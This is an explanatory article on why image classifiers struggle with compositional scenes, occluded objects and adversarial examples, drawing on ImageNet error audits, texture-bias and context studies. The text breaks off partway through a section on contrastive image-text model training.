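# Why image classifiers still fail on compositional scenes, occluded objects and adversarial examples, and how much it matters

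## What does an image classifier do, and what are the three failures?

An image classifier takes an image and returns a label, or a score for each of several labels. Given a photograph of a tabby on a sofa, it should return "cat". Current classifiers do this well on ordinary photographs, but three kinds of image have long given them trouble. In a compositional scene, the right description depends on how objects, attributes and relations combine, not only on which objects are present. For example, a statue of a man on a horse doesn't contain a real man or horse. Occlusion means that something in front of an object (the occluder) hides part of it. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has deliberately altered to make the classifier err, while people still see what was there before.

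### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an 800 by 600 pixel colour picture. Each pixel has three values between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, which makes 1.44 million numbers in all. Nobody knows how to write rules for recognising a cat from those numbers, since every one of them can change when the camera moves.

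Comparing images pixel by pixel does not work either. Li and colleagues show a portrait next to three altered copies, one with parts blocked out, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three copies have the same pixel-by-pixel distance from the original, though a person would see no change in the shifted copy and an obvious change in the blocked one. A classifier therefore needs a better description of the image than its pixels, and a neural network learns one from labelled examples. This description, called an embedding, is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. *Image Classification* (2025), another university lecture, defines the embedding as a function from height × width × 3 pixel values to d numbers, and considers the function good if it places similar images close together.

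Most image classifiers use one of two designs. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a grid that responds to a vertical edge will do so anywhere in the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares called patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and updates each list with information from all the others. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Computers Are Getting Much Better at Image Recognition*, transformers are gradually replacing convolutional networks.

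The network then gives each label a raw score, the logit. In the simplest case this is one more weighted sum. Li and colleagues work it through for a toy image of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, plus a constant of 1.1, so the cat score is

0.2×56 − 0.5×231 + 0.1×24 + 2.0×2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

The weights for "dog" give the same pixels a score of 437.9, by far the highest, so the classifier outputs "dog". A modern network typically computes this last sum from the embedding instead of the raw pixels, but the arithmetic is the same.

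Logits can be any size and can be negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

probability of label i = e^(logit i) / (sum of e^(logit j) over all labels j).

Every result is positive and together they add up to 1, which makes them what *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls a valid probability distribution. Li and colleagues illustrate the step with the scores 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. Suppose a network with only three labels gives those scores to a photograph of an equestrian statue:

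| Label | Logit | e^logit | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| horse | 5.1 | 164.0 | 0.869 |
| statue | 3.2 | 24.5 | 0.130 |
| bicycle | −1.7 | 0.2 | 0.001 |

The network returns "horse" with a probability of 87%. Softmax never changes the order of the labels, so a system that needs only the top label can skip it and take the largest logit, as Ontario Tech University's *Linear Neural Networks for Classification* points out. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. The logit for "horse" is 1.9 higher than the logit for "statue", which makes "horse" about 6.7 (e^1.9) times as probable. Any change to the image that reduces this gap by more than 1.9 changes the answer.

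The probabilities also add up to 1 whatever the picture shows. Given a picture of a teapot, this network would still divide the probability among horse, statue and bicycle, because it has no "none of these" class.

### Three kinds of classifier

The network in that example is a fixed-label network. Its builders choose the labels before training, and it outputs one logit for each. To add a label, they must retrain at least the last layer.

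Developers train a contrastive image-text model, such as CLIP or SigLIP, on pairs of images and captions until matching images and captions have similar embeddings. The model has no built-in list of labels, so to use it as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each label ("a photo of a horse", "a photo of a statue"). Changing the list means typing new captions, which takes about a minute. The model embeds the captions and the image, then picks the label whose caption embedding is most similar to the image embedding, using similarity in place of a logit.

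Multimodal language models such as GPT-4o take an image and a question, and answer in text. An answer such as "an equestrian monument in bronze" may be correct but not match any label on a given list. To score such a model as a classifier, a researcher has to map its words to a label. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual ways of doing that. Researchers can offer the model four options, which makes the task easy and inflates its score. They can put all 1,000 labels in the prompt and ask for one, but models sometimes answer with a label that is not on the list. Or they can let the model answer freely and use a text encoder to find the label nearest in meaning.

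LLaVA-OneVision, an openly available model, scored 43.4% when its answer had to match one of the 1,000 listed labels exactly and 62.0% when it could answer freely, so nearly 19 percentage points of its apparent error came from the scoring.

### The ImageNet test

Most claims about the accuracy of classifiers are based on ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that made it the standard test. The contest used 1,000 labels, from dog breeds to household objects, and photographs from Flickr and other search engines. Each photograph has only one official label, because labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much.

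If a picture shows a strawberry and an apple but its one official label is "strawberry", a classifier that returns "apple" has made no real mistake. The organisers therefore let each system name five labels. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images for which the official label is among the five highest-scoring ones, and top-1 accuracy is the share for which it is the highest-scoring one. If the official label of the equestrian photograph were "statue", the network above would fail on top-1 and pass on top-5.

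The winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010. It fell to 16.4% in 2012, when a University of Toronto team entered a large convolutional network, and to 6.7% in 2014 with Google's GoogLeNet. By 2017 it was 2.25%, according to Birchfield's *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Russakovsky and colleagues also had two people take the test. One practised on 500 images and then got 5.1% of 1,500 wrong; the other practised on 100 and got about 12% of 258 wrong. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, the first published result below the better human score. The paper cautions that this does not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

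Researchers today mostly quote top-1 accuracy. Kisel and colleagues ran all three kinds of classifier on the same 31,250 ImageNet photographs, leaving out most of the wildlife classes that only an expert can tell apart:

| Model | Kind | Top-1 accuracy, original labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-02 | fixed-label network | 90.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | contrastive image-text model | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | multimodal language model | 76.4% |
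| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 68.7% |

EVA-02 has an advantage because its training included ImageNet's own training images and labels. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kisel and colleagues left out the newer GPT-5 only because of problems with its programming interface. Part of the gap also comes from errors in the official labels. On labels that the team redid by hand, GPT-4o rises to 82.4% while EVA-02 stays at 90.0%. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to what the newest language models can do with images, but it does show that a network trained for one fixed list of categories can beat far more general systems on that list.

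### Average error and worst-case error

All of these figures are averages over a particular set of photographs. They are a guide to a classifier's performance in use as long as the images it is given resemble that set. If the mix of images changes, the average changes too, even though the classifier is the same.

To measure worst-case error, the tester first decides which changes to an image are allowed, such as all changes too small for a person to notice. An image then counts as an error if the classifier mislabels even one allowed version of it. A classifier can have an average error of 2% and a worst-case error close to 100%, because nearly every image it labels correctly can have an allowed version that it mislabels. This matters when an attacker can try many versions of an image to find one that the classifier gets wrong.

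Take the equestrian statue again, and three photographs of it.

The first photo is plain and well lit. A fixed-label network without "statue" in its list cannot give the right answer, and "horse" may be its closest label. A contrastive model has to distinguish "a statue of a man on a horse" from "a man on a horse", and both from "a horse on a man", although these captions share nearly all their words. The model may miss that the statue is a depiction of a horse and not a real one, or it may fail at binding, which means assigning each role to the right object (here, who rides and who is ridden). The answer "horse" is fine for someone searching holiday pictures, but it would cause an error in a livestock count.

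In the second photograph, a hedge hides the lower half of the statue, including the horse's legs and most of its body. This removes much of the evidence for "horse" and adds a large area of leaves, which is evidence for something else. Li and colleagues list occlusion among the standard difficulties of the field, along with clutter, odd lighting and changes of viewpoint. A person usually fills in the rest of the horse without noticing. If the classifier returns "hedge", that answer is not clearly wrong, so this failure is hard to measure with one label per image.

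The third photograph looks identical to the first, but someone has changed its pixel values by amounts too small to notice, choosing the changes so that the logit for "bicycle" exceeds the one for "horse". With the scores in the table above, the changes must close a gap of 6.8. Attacks of this kind do work. According to Smithsonian magazine, a student-run group at MIT added imperceptible noise to a picture of a cat in 2017, and Google's InceptionV3 classifier labelled it guacamole.

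The first two photographs show scenes that occur without anyone trying to deceive a classifier. Statues and hedges are common in towns, so a test on a representative sample of street photographs will capture these failures in proportion to how often such scenes occur. Someone has to make the third photograph deliberately, so a test on ordinary images, however large, can't show how a classifier handles it.

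### An argument from 2015

When classifiers first matched people on ImageNet, people already disagreed about how much these failures mattered in practice. In *Discussion of concrete near-to-middle term trends in AI*, a 2015 thread on the forum LessWrong, one participant denied that computers were better than humans at any everyday vision task. Another replied that "Machine vision is quite nearly a solved problem," citing ImageNet error rates of 6.66% for the previous year's contest winner, 5.1% for a human and 4.94% for the newest paper, and predicting about 3% by the end of that year's contest.

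A third commenter, a mathematician who had spent years on computer input devices, answered by looking at which images each side got wrong. People had trouble with dog breeds and with remembering a thousand categories, which are hardly failures of vision. Computers misclassified objects that were small or thin, partly hidden, surrounded by other objects, unexpectedly coloured, seen from unusual angles, or shown indirectly in paintings, models or shadows. The commenter argued that such images were rare in the test set, but that trouble with them could be a much more serious handicap in everyday use than trouble with dog breeds. The commenter had learned from input devices that something can work 99% of the time and still be almost unusable because of the last 1%. But the commenter allowed that vision might turn out like chess, where computers came to beat the best players despite some basic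 weaknesses.

The optimist was about right on the benchmark, as the 2.25% error rate of 2017 shows. The objection still holds, because it concerns what the benchmark leaves out. Russakovsky and colleagues had inspected GoogLeNet's roughly 100 errors on 1,500 test images. They attributed about six to statues, sketches, toys and other abstract representations, and listed heavy occlusion among the infrequent causes. The small count doesn't show that GoogLeNet handled abstract representations well, because they did not report how many the sample contained. If there were ten, GoogLeNet failed on most of them.

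A classifier's overall error depends on the prevalence of hard images, meaning their share of the images it receives. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of ordinary images and 40% of hard ones (invented figures). If hard images make up 1% of the total, its overall error is 0.01×40% + 0.99×2%, or about 2.4%, and hardly anyone will notice the weakness. If they make up 30%, the same classifier's overall error is 13.4%. Neither commenter gave a figure for prevalence outside ImageNet, or for how much harm a mistake on a hard image would do.

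## What mistakes remain on ordinary photographs?

Overall accuracy doesn't show which images a classifier gets wrong, or whether a person would agree that its answers are wrong. To find out, several teams since 2020 have examined classifiers' errors on ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 labelled photographs that researchers use as its public test. Some teams checked the errors photograph by photograph. A large share of the recorded errors were mistakes in the official labels.

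### Errors in the answer key

ImageNet's builders searched the web for the name of a class, then asked people whether that class was present in each picture. This goes wrong when a label seems plausible by itself but another fits better. For example, a photograph of a school bus was labelled "passenger car". In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) let raters compare several labels at once. Models proposed candidate labels for every photograph. The team kept the official label where all the models agreed with it, and had five raters judge the candidates for each of the other 24,889 photographs. Under the new labels, a prediction is correct if it matches any label the raters accepted.

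The official labels agreed with the raters 90.0% of the time. Two models of the time, Noisy Student and BiT-L, agreed with them slightly more often, at just over 90.5%.

Some of the models' success on ImageNet's official labels came from picking up cues to which of several correct labels the dataset's builders would choose. Photographs of desktop computers, for example, usually also show a monitor and a keyboard, and all three are ImageNet classes. A classifier that picked at random among the correct labels would match the official one in about 30% of the "desktop computer" photographs, but the Noisy Student model matched it in 71%.

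Beyer and colleagues then showed raters a sample of apparent mistakes, each next to the supposedly correct labels and example photographs of those classes. Raters could call the prediction a clear mistake, not a mistake, or undecidable. More accurate models made fewer clear mistakes, so the progress on ImageNet was real. But raters accepted many predictions that were wrong according to the official labels, and they often couldn't decide between similar animals. They could also choose "depiction of A as B", which would presumably have covered toys and drawings, but they didn't use it. Either such errors were rare in the sample or the raters didn't see depiction as the reason for them.

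Ordinary raters struggle to check a model that can tell apart more dog breeds than they can. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) used an expert panel of five to review every remaining error that a large vision transformer (3 billion parameters, 89.5% top-1 accuracy) made on 20,000 validation photographs. An earlier team had already recorded all the correct labels it could find for these photographs, but the transformer still made 676 apparent mistakes.

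The panel looked up class definitions, searched the web for similar images and discussed every disagreement. In one case the model had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found that its taxis were the same type of car with the same design of licence plate, so they marked the answer correct. The panel set aside 298 of the 676 mistakes (44%) because the prediction was right, the case was unclear or there was a problem with the label, leaving 378.

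Reviewers have repeatedly found that about half of a good model's apparent mistakes are not clearly mistakes. When the same panel checked 198 new predictions from a second model, Greedy Soups, that disagreed with the labels, 92 were either correct or impossible to score fairly. In 2026 Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to look again at difficult photographs they had just labelled, where GPT-4o disagreed with them. The annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside their own, about half of the time. It isn't surprising that each side is often wrong when a good model and a careful label disagree. But an ImageNet error rate of a few per cent may be nearly twice the true rate if nobody has reviewed the errors.

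### The 378 real mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues sorted the 378 mistakes by how the wrong answer related to the picture:

| Kind of mistake | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confusion of two similar classes | 64.0% | a wall clock labelled "sundial" |
| Object not on ImageNet's list, given a similar label | 14.3% | a chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Answer suggested by the surroundings | 13.8% | a desk with a monitor and mouse labelled "desktop computer", with no computer in view |
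| Untypical member of its class | 7.9% | a stove labelled "hamper" |

The panel also rated how serious each mistake was. A mistake was major if a person who knew the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, such as "jigsaw puzzle" for pieces of dough. The panel counted 155 major mistakes, which is about 40% of the 378, 23% of the original 676, and less than 1% of the photographs tested.

The table has no row for occlusion or relations between objects. The panel classified the answers, not the causes of difficulty, so a half-hidden object could appear in any row.

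Current methods can avoid some major mistakes. The team collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four quite different models had made major mistakes. CoCa, another large model from 2022, got 42 of them right after extra training on ImageNet, but only 24 without it. More accurate models can also make new mistakes. Greedy Soups corrected 209 of the transformer's errors but mislabelled 170 photographs that the transformer had got right.

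How would a person have done? Shankar and colleagues had tested people in *Evaluating machine accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), using 1,000 of the same photographs and counting any correct label. Vasudevan and colleagues rescored the best of those people on their improved labels, together with the two models:

| | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
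| Vision transformer | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

The models' lead comes entirely from photographs of organisms, where the test requires telling apart similar breeds and species. The mathematician in the 2015 thread had made the same point about dog breeds. On objects, the best person still did better than the models, but beat Greedy Soups by only one or two photographs.

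### Sorting the errors of 962 models

An expert panel can't review hundreds of models, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) wrote a program to sort the errors and ran it on 962 models (*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*). The program first discards answers that fit an overlapping class ("tusker" for an African elephant) or another object in the picture. It then counts an error as a confusion of similar classes if the answer and a correct label belong to the same one of 161 groups, which the team defined by hand. Further steps check for objects missing from ImageNet's list, untypical specimens (taken from the panel's notes) and pairs of classes that often appear together, such as a ski and a ski mask. The program counts the remaining errors as model failures.

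Across the 962 models, these failures fell faster than the total number of errors. For man-made objects, the decline became about three times as steep once a model passed roughly 93% accuracy on the multi-label test. Models with more training data also had a smaller share of these failures than others with the same accuracy. Confusion between similar classes accounted for up to 88% of the errors on organisms but at most 50% of those on man-made objects. Misleading surroundings accounted for up to 15% of the best models' errors on man-made objects.

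The program's categories are rough. It found an explanation for 316 of the vision transformer's 378 errors, and for 73% of these it chose the same category as the panel. It recognised only seven of the 52 errors that the panel attributed to surroundings. The panel judged 25 of the 62 errors labelled "model failure" to be mere confusions of similar classes, so that label doesn't always mean an absurd answer. The share of any single category is less trustworthy than the overall trend, which is that better classifiers make fewer mistakes and a smaller proportion of those mistakes are strange.

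### Scores on corrected labels in 2026

Reviewing only the errors misses photographs that the model and the official label both get wrong in the same way. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by relabelling the entire validation set. Seven trained annotators, helped by suggestions from several models, drew a box around every object that stood out.

Annotators found that about 12% of ImageNet's official labels were wrong. In 4,150 photographs they found other ImageNet classes but not the official one, and in a further 1,886 they found no ImageNet class. A third of the photographs contained more than one class.

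The table gives accuracy for four of the ten models tested, excluding photographs with no correct label. "Undisputed" photographs have a single correct label, which is the same in the old and new versions. "Disputed" photographs also have a single correct label, but it differs from the official one.

| Model | Official labels | Corrected labels | Undisputed | Disputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
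| EVA-02 (fixed-label) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (contrastive) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (language model) | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL (language model) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% |

The team chose EVA-02 because it led a public ranking of ImageNet models. It scored 91.4%, and the counts imply about 4,150 errors, two-thirds of them on the 9% of photographs whose official label was wrong. EVA-02 learned from labels of the same kind, so it tends to repeat their mistakes. But these photographs are also hard in themselves, since GPT-5.4, which had no such training, fails on more than half of them too. Some of the new labels are probably wrong as well, given how often the annotators changed their minds in the GPT-4o experiment. EVA-02 is wrong on only 3.1% of undisputed photographs, which is a better estimate of its error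 rate on clear pictures of one kind of thing.

By contrast, only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's errors are on photographs with a wrong official label, and it misclassifies 19% of the photographs whose labels are undisputed. An experiment by Kisel and colleagues with the older GPT-4o, using 625 photographs, suggests why. Given four options, with the wrong ones picked at random, GPT-4o chose the official label 99.6% of the time. This fell to 90.7% when the wrong options were classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one, and to 74.7% when all 1,000 classes were available. GPT-4o could nearly always identify roughly what a photograph showed, and most of its errors came from choosing between similar labels.

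Volkov's team let the language models answer freely, without a list of classes to choose from. In the earlier study, GPT-4o scored 5.5 percentage points lower without the list than with it. GPT-5.4's 77.6% may therefore be a few points too low, but its gap to EVA-02 is much larger than that.

### How common are occlusion and crowded scenes?

Unlike these audits, *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) recorded what made a photograph difficult. For each of the 50,000 validation photographs, a trained annotator looked at three typical pictures of the same class and ticked which of 16 factors set the photograph apart.

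| Factor | Photographs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another object hides part of it | 219 | 0.4% |
| A person hides part of it | 105 | 0.2% |
| Part of it lies outside the frame | 1,504 | 3.0% |
| Another prominent object is present | 1,837 | 3.7% |

They then calculated an error ratio for each factor, which is the error rate on photographs with that factor divided by the error rate on all photographs. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratio for occlusion was slightly above 2. Since its overall error rate was 16%, it must have been wrong on about a third of the occluded photographs. Its error rate was not noticeably higher when the edge of the frame cut off an object. The ratio for extra objects was about 2.0 for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, but only 1.2 for SimCLR, a network that learns its embeddings without labels.

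These ratios come from few photographs because the team counted only the most important factor in each one, which left 140 cases of occlusion and 41 of multiple objects. The official labels are also less reliable on the kinds of photograph that models often misclassify, so label errors account for some of the extra error, and perhaps most of it for multiple objects. When Volkov and colleagues accepted any correct label, EVA-02 scored 91.1% on photographs with several classes and 91.5% on those with one.

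The counts are probably too low as well. Youbi Idrissi's annotators ticked "multiple objects" for 3.7% of photographs, whereas Volkov's found several classes in 33.3%. Most of this difference must come from the instructions, because Youbi Idrissi's annotators ticked only what set a photograph apart from typical pictures of its class. They would not tick "multiple objects" for a monitor with a keyboard next to it if typical pictures of monitors include keyboards too. Nor would they tick occlusion for a class whose members are usually half hidden, so 0.6% is best taken as a minimum for occlusion in ImageNet.

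### From prevalence to importance

The arithmetic that gives a classifier's overall error from the prevalence of hard images also gives the share of its errors that those images supply. Suppose that 5% of the images a system receives are occluded, that it errs on 20% of those, and that it errs on 8% of the rest (invented figures). Then

errors from occluded images: 0.05 × 20% = 1.0% of all images

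errors from other images: 0.95 × 8% = 7.6% of all images

share of errors due to occluded images: 1.0 / (1.0 + 7.6) = 11.6%.

Occluded images account for about 12% of all errors, more than twice their share of the images. But lowering their error rate to 8%, the rate for the other images, would only reduce the overall error rate from 8.6% to 8.0%. If half of the images were occluded and both error rates stayed the same, occluded images would account for 71% of all errors.

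The share of errors that come from photographs with a given factor equals the factor's prevalence multiplied by its error ratio. Occlusion has a prevalence of about 0.6% in ImageNet and an error ratio of about 2, so photographs with occlusion account for roughly 1% of the vision transformer's errors. Solving occlusion completely would therefore barely improve the model's ImageNet score.

Depictions of objects also account for few of the remaining errors. Volkov and colleagues marked the toys, drawings and sculptures among the photographs with a single label and found 410, or 1.3%. EVA-02 erred on 12.7% of them, compared with 8.5% of all single-label photographs, so they account for about 2% of its errors there. EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, erred on 21% of the depictions. GPT-5.4 lost only about two percentage points on them, a difference of nine photographs that could be chance.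 The corrected label for a woollen cucumber is "cucumber" as well as "wool", so a high score on these photographs shows that a model recognises what something depicts, but not whether it can tell the depiction from the real thing.

### Photographs selected to be hard

If hard images are rare in a normal test set, researchers can collect a test set that contains only hard ones. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues published ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 networks had misclassified with high confidence. They called these photographs "natural adversarial examples". ObjectNet, a 2019 set of everyday photographs, shows objects in a wider range of settings than ImageNet does.

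Volkov and colleagues compared the answers of GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 on both sets to look for label errors, and their counts also give a rough idea of how hard the sets still are. On ImageNet-A, the two models gave the same answer for 3,541 photographs, and 85% of these answers matched the official label. Both models were therefore right on about 40% of the whole set, so each must score at least that. The same calculation gives 58% for ObjectNet and 60% for ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers closely followed the original ImageNet procedure. For these two models, ObjectNet is about as hard as a fresh set of ordinary ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-A is still clearly harder, though both models do much better on it than the networks its makers used to select the photographs, which failed on them.

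The audit also estimated that at least 433 photographs in ImageNet-A (5.8%) and 436 in ObjectNet (2.3%) have a wrong label. The reasoning is that when two very different models agree with each other but not with the label, the label is usually wrong. The audit measured how often this fails on ImageNet and assumed the same failure rate for the other datasets. That assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, because its photographs were chosen for misleading models. If both models make the same mistake on a photograph, the method counts it as a label error.

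A set selected in this way is also hard only relative to the models used to select it. Mayo and colleagues (2023) measured difficulty by how long a person has to look at a photograph to recognise what is in it, and that measure doesn't change when a better model comes out.

Classifiers are also weak on unusual poses, which normal test sets don't reveal. *Strike (with) a Pose*, a 2019 paper that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues cite as evidence of brittleness, reported that strange poses of familiar objects easily fool neural networks. Photographs of such poses, like a bus lying on its side, are too rare in ImageNet to affect the average. In *ImageNet-X*, annotators ticked pose for 80% of all photographs, so the category includes ordinary differences such as a dog facing left instead of right. The category's error ratio is below 1, but that doesn't show that current models handle unusual poses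 well.

### The photographer's share of the work

People selected all of these test photographs. A photographer chose a subject, usually got most of it into the frame, and decided to put the picture online. ImageNet's builders then kept a picture only if people could confirm that it contained the class, which must have removed many of the worst cases of occlusion. Images from a camera on a car or above a warehouse door don't go through this selection.

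Volkov and colleagues tested how much the framing contributes by cutting out each of the 96,051 boxes that their annotators had drawn and giving the cut-outs to the models one at a time. The accuracy of EVA-02, a classifier, fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 58.0% on the cut-outs. Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, which put it slightly ahead of EVA-02.

Some of this loss is not a failure of vision, because many of the cut-outs are small and some objects are ambiguous without their setting. A white smear on skin, for example, could be sunscreen or body paint if the photograph doesn't show a beach or a festival around it. But even when the team used only the largest object in each photograph, EVA-02's accuracy was just 80.6%. Its error rate had more than doubled, although the team had not hidden any part of the object or altered any pixels inside the box.

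## Why is a statue of a man on a horse hard to classify?

A correct description of a bronze statue of a man on a horse has to name the man and the horse, put the man on top, and make clear that both are bronze. A classifier can recognise every part of the statue and still get the description wrong.

### One label can't state a relation

"Horse", "man" and "statue" all fit the photograph, but softmax makes the probabilities of all labels sum to 1, so a higher probability for one leaves less for the others. If the official label is "statue", training also treats any probability on "horse" as an error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, even though the picture contains the shape of a horse.

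A network can avoid this competition by giving each label its own yes-or-no probability, which would let it return "horse", "man" and "statue" together. But those labels don't specify who is on what or which figures are bronze, so they also fit a rider trotting past a statue of a general, or a tourist who has climbed onto a bronze horse.

ImageNet rarely exposes this weakness. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) points out that ImageNet's collection methods favoured typical views of single objects, so a network can score well by exploiting regularities in the dataset.

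### More combinations than photographs

Developers could add a label for each combination, such as "man on horse". With 1,000 kinds of object and 50 relations, the number of labels would be

1,000 × 50 × 1,000 = 50 million.

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, or one for every 38 of these triples. Most triples are absurd, such as a teapot wearing a bridge. If only 1% were plausible and the images were spread evenly among them, each would have 2.6 images.

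Real photographs show some relations between objects far more often than others. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, took 23,937 test cases from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs with annotated objects and relations. "To the left of" and "to the right of" account for 65% of the cases, while "carrying" and "cutting" have 12 cases each.

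Contrastive image-text models train on far more pictures. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) tested several CLIP models whose training data came from a set of two billion image-caption pairs, or 40 pairs for each of the 50 million triples. But if each object can also have one of 20 attributes, such as "bronze" or "wooden", the number of combinations grows 400-fold, to 20 billion.

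A model can't rely on having seen every combination of objects and relations, so it has to learn "man", "horse" and "on" separately and put them together. People do this easily, and most can picture a horse on a man without having seen one. Networks may be able to do it too, but they only learn to combine parts if their training rewards that, and simpler strategies do surprisingly well on ordinary photographs.

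### Adding up local evidence

To find out how far a network can get without using layout, Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built one that ignores it by design. Their BagNet divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into small overlapping patches, at most 33 pixels wide. For each patch it computes the evidence for every class, with no information about the rest of the picture. Then it takes an average:

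logit for "horse" = average, over all patches, of the evidence for "horse" in that patch.

This formula doesn't include a patch's position. If someone cut out the man and pasted him under the horse, the logits would stay the same, apart from the effect of patches along the cut edges. Brendel and Bethge remark that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

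Even so, BagNet's top five answers included the official label for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With patches only 17 pixels wide, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

BagNet's score shows that most ImageNet photographs can be classified without using layout. To test whether ordinary networks also make little use of it, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that kept local textures but destroyed overall shapes. The accuracy of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize.

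That scrambling method doesn't work for newer designs such as ResNet, so the team also masked parts of photographs. In BagNet, the effect of masking several distant parts together equals the sum of their separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart. The difference between the combined effect and the sum was larger in deeper and more accurate networks, which suggests that they made more use of how distant parts fit together.

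### A cat with the skin of an elephant

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), tested shape against texture by using software to give one object the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 labelled that picture "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%. People and four networks then classified 1,280 such images, choosing among 16 categories. The table leaves out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

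| | Answered by shape | Answered by texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. A second experiment is more useful today because it traces the bias to the training images. The team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue to the class. After training on these pictures, the same ResNet-50 design answered by shape 81% of the time. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on normal photographs, but only 10.0% when the team trained and tested it on the repainted ones.

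Learning shape improves a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet only slightly. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet, a copy whose textures are replaced with those of paintings, and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Its top-1 accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 76.1% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone.

The statue has a horse's outline but a bronze surface, so a network that relies on texture loses much of its evidence for "horse". More shape bias would solve only part of the problem, because a network that used only shape couldn't tell the statue from a living animal.

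### Familiar surroundings

Classifiers also use the background as evidence. Some striking examples come from object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions in a picture of a living room. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it "chair" in one. Depending on where the elephant was, the detector also stopped reporting a cup or a book, or relabelled a chair as a couch.

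The team repeated this with 29 photographs, trying many positions in each. By a fairly loose standard, the pasted object disturbed detection of the original objects in 20.6% of positions. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered part of the scene, and the figure was 4.5% when it covered none of the original objects.

Unfamiliar combinations may explain the effect, but so may the unnaturally sharp edges that pasting creates. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw the effect even when they copied an object within the same photograph, which added no new kind of object to the scene. They also showed that a detector uses features from neighbouring pixels when it labels an object. The detector labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra", and still did after they blanked everything outside the cat's bounding box. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the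 label changed to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

Later research supports the idea that detectors learn objects' typical surroundings. *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* (2021) generated pictures of single objects from what detectors had learned, and other objects appeared around them in their usual positions. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) proposes exploiting this by labeling each object once with its surroundings and once without, and flagging it as out of place if the two labels differ.

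Using context is usually sensible, and the cut-out experiment by Volkov and colleagues gave an idea of how much classifiers depend on it. A plinth and paving stones are useful evidence that the horse in the square is a statue. A bronze horse in a meadow has neither, and the grass around it is evidence that the horse is real.

### Captions seldom reward word order

Users of a contrastive model can describe relations in the captions they type, but whether the model distinguishes "man on horse" from "horse on man" depends on its training. CLIP's training compares every image in a batch with every caption in the batch, and adjusts the model so that each image is most similar to its own caption.

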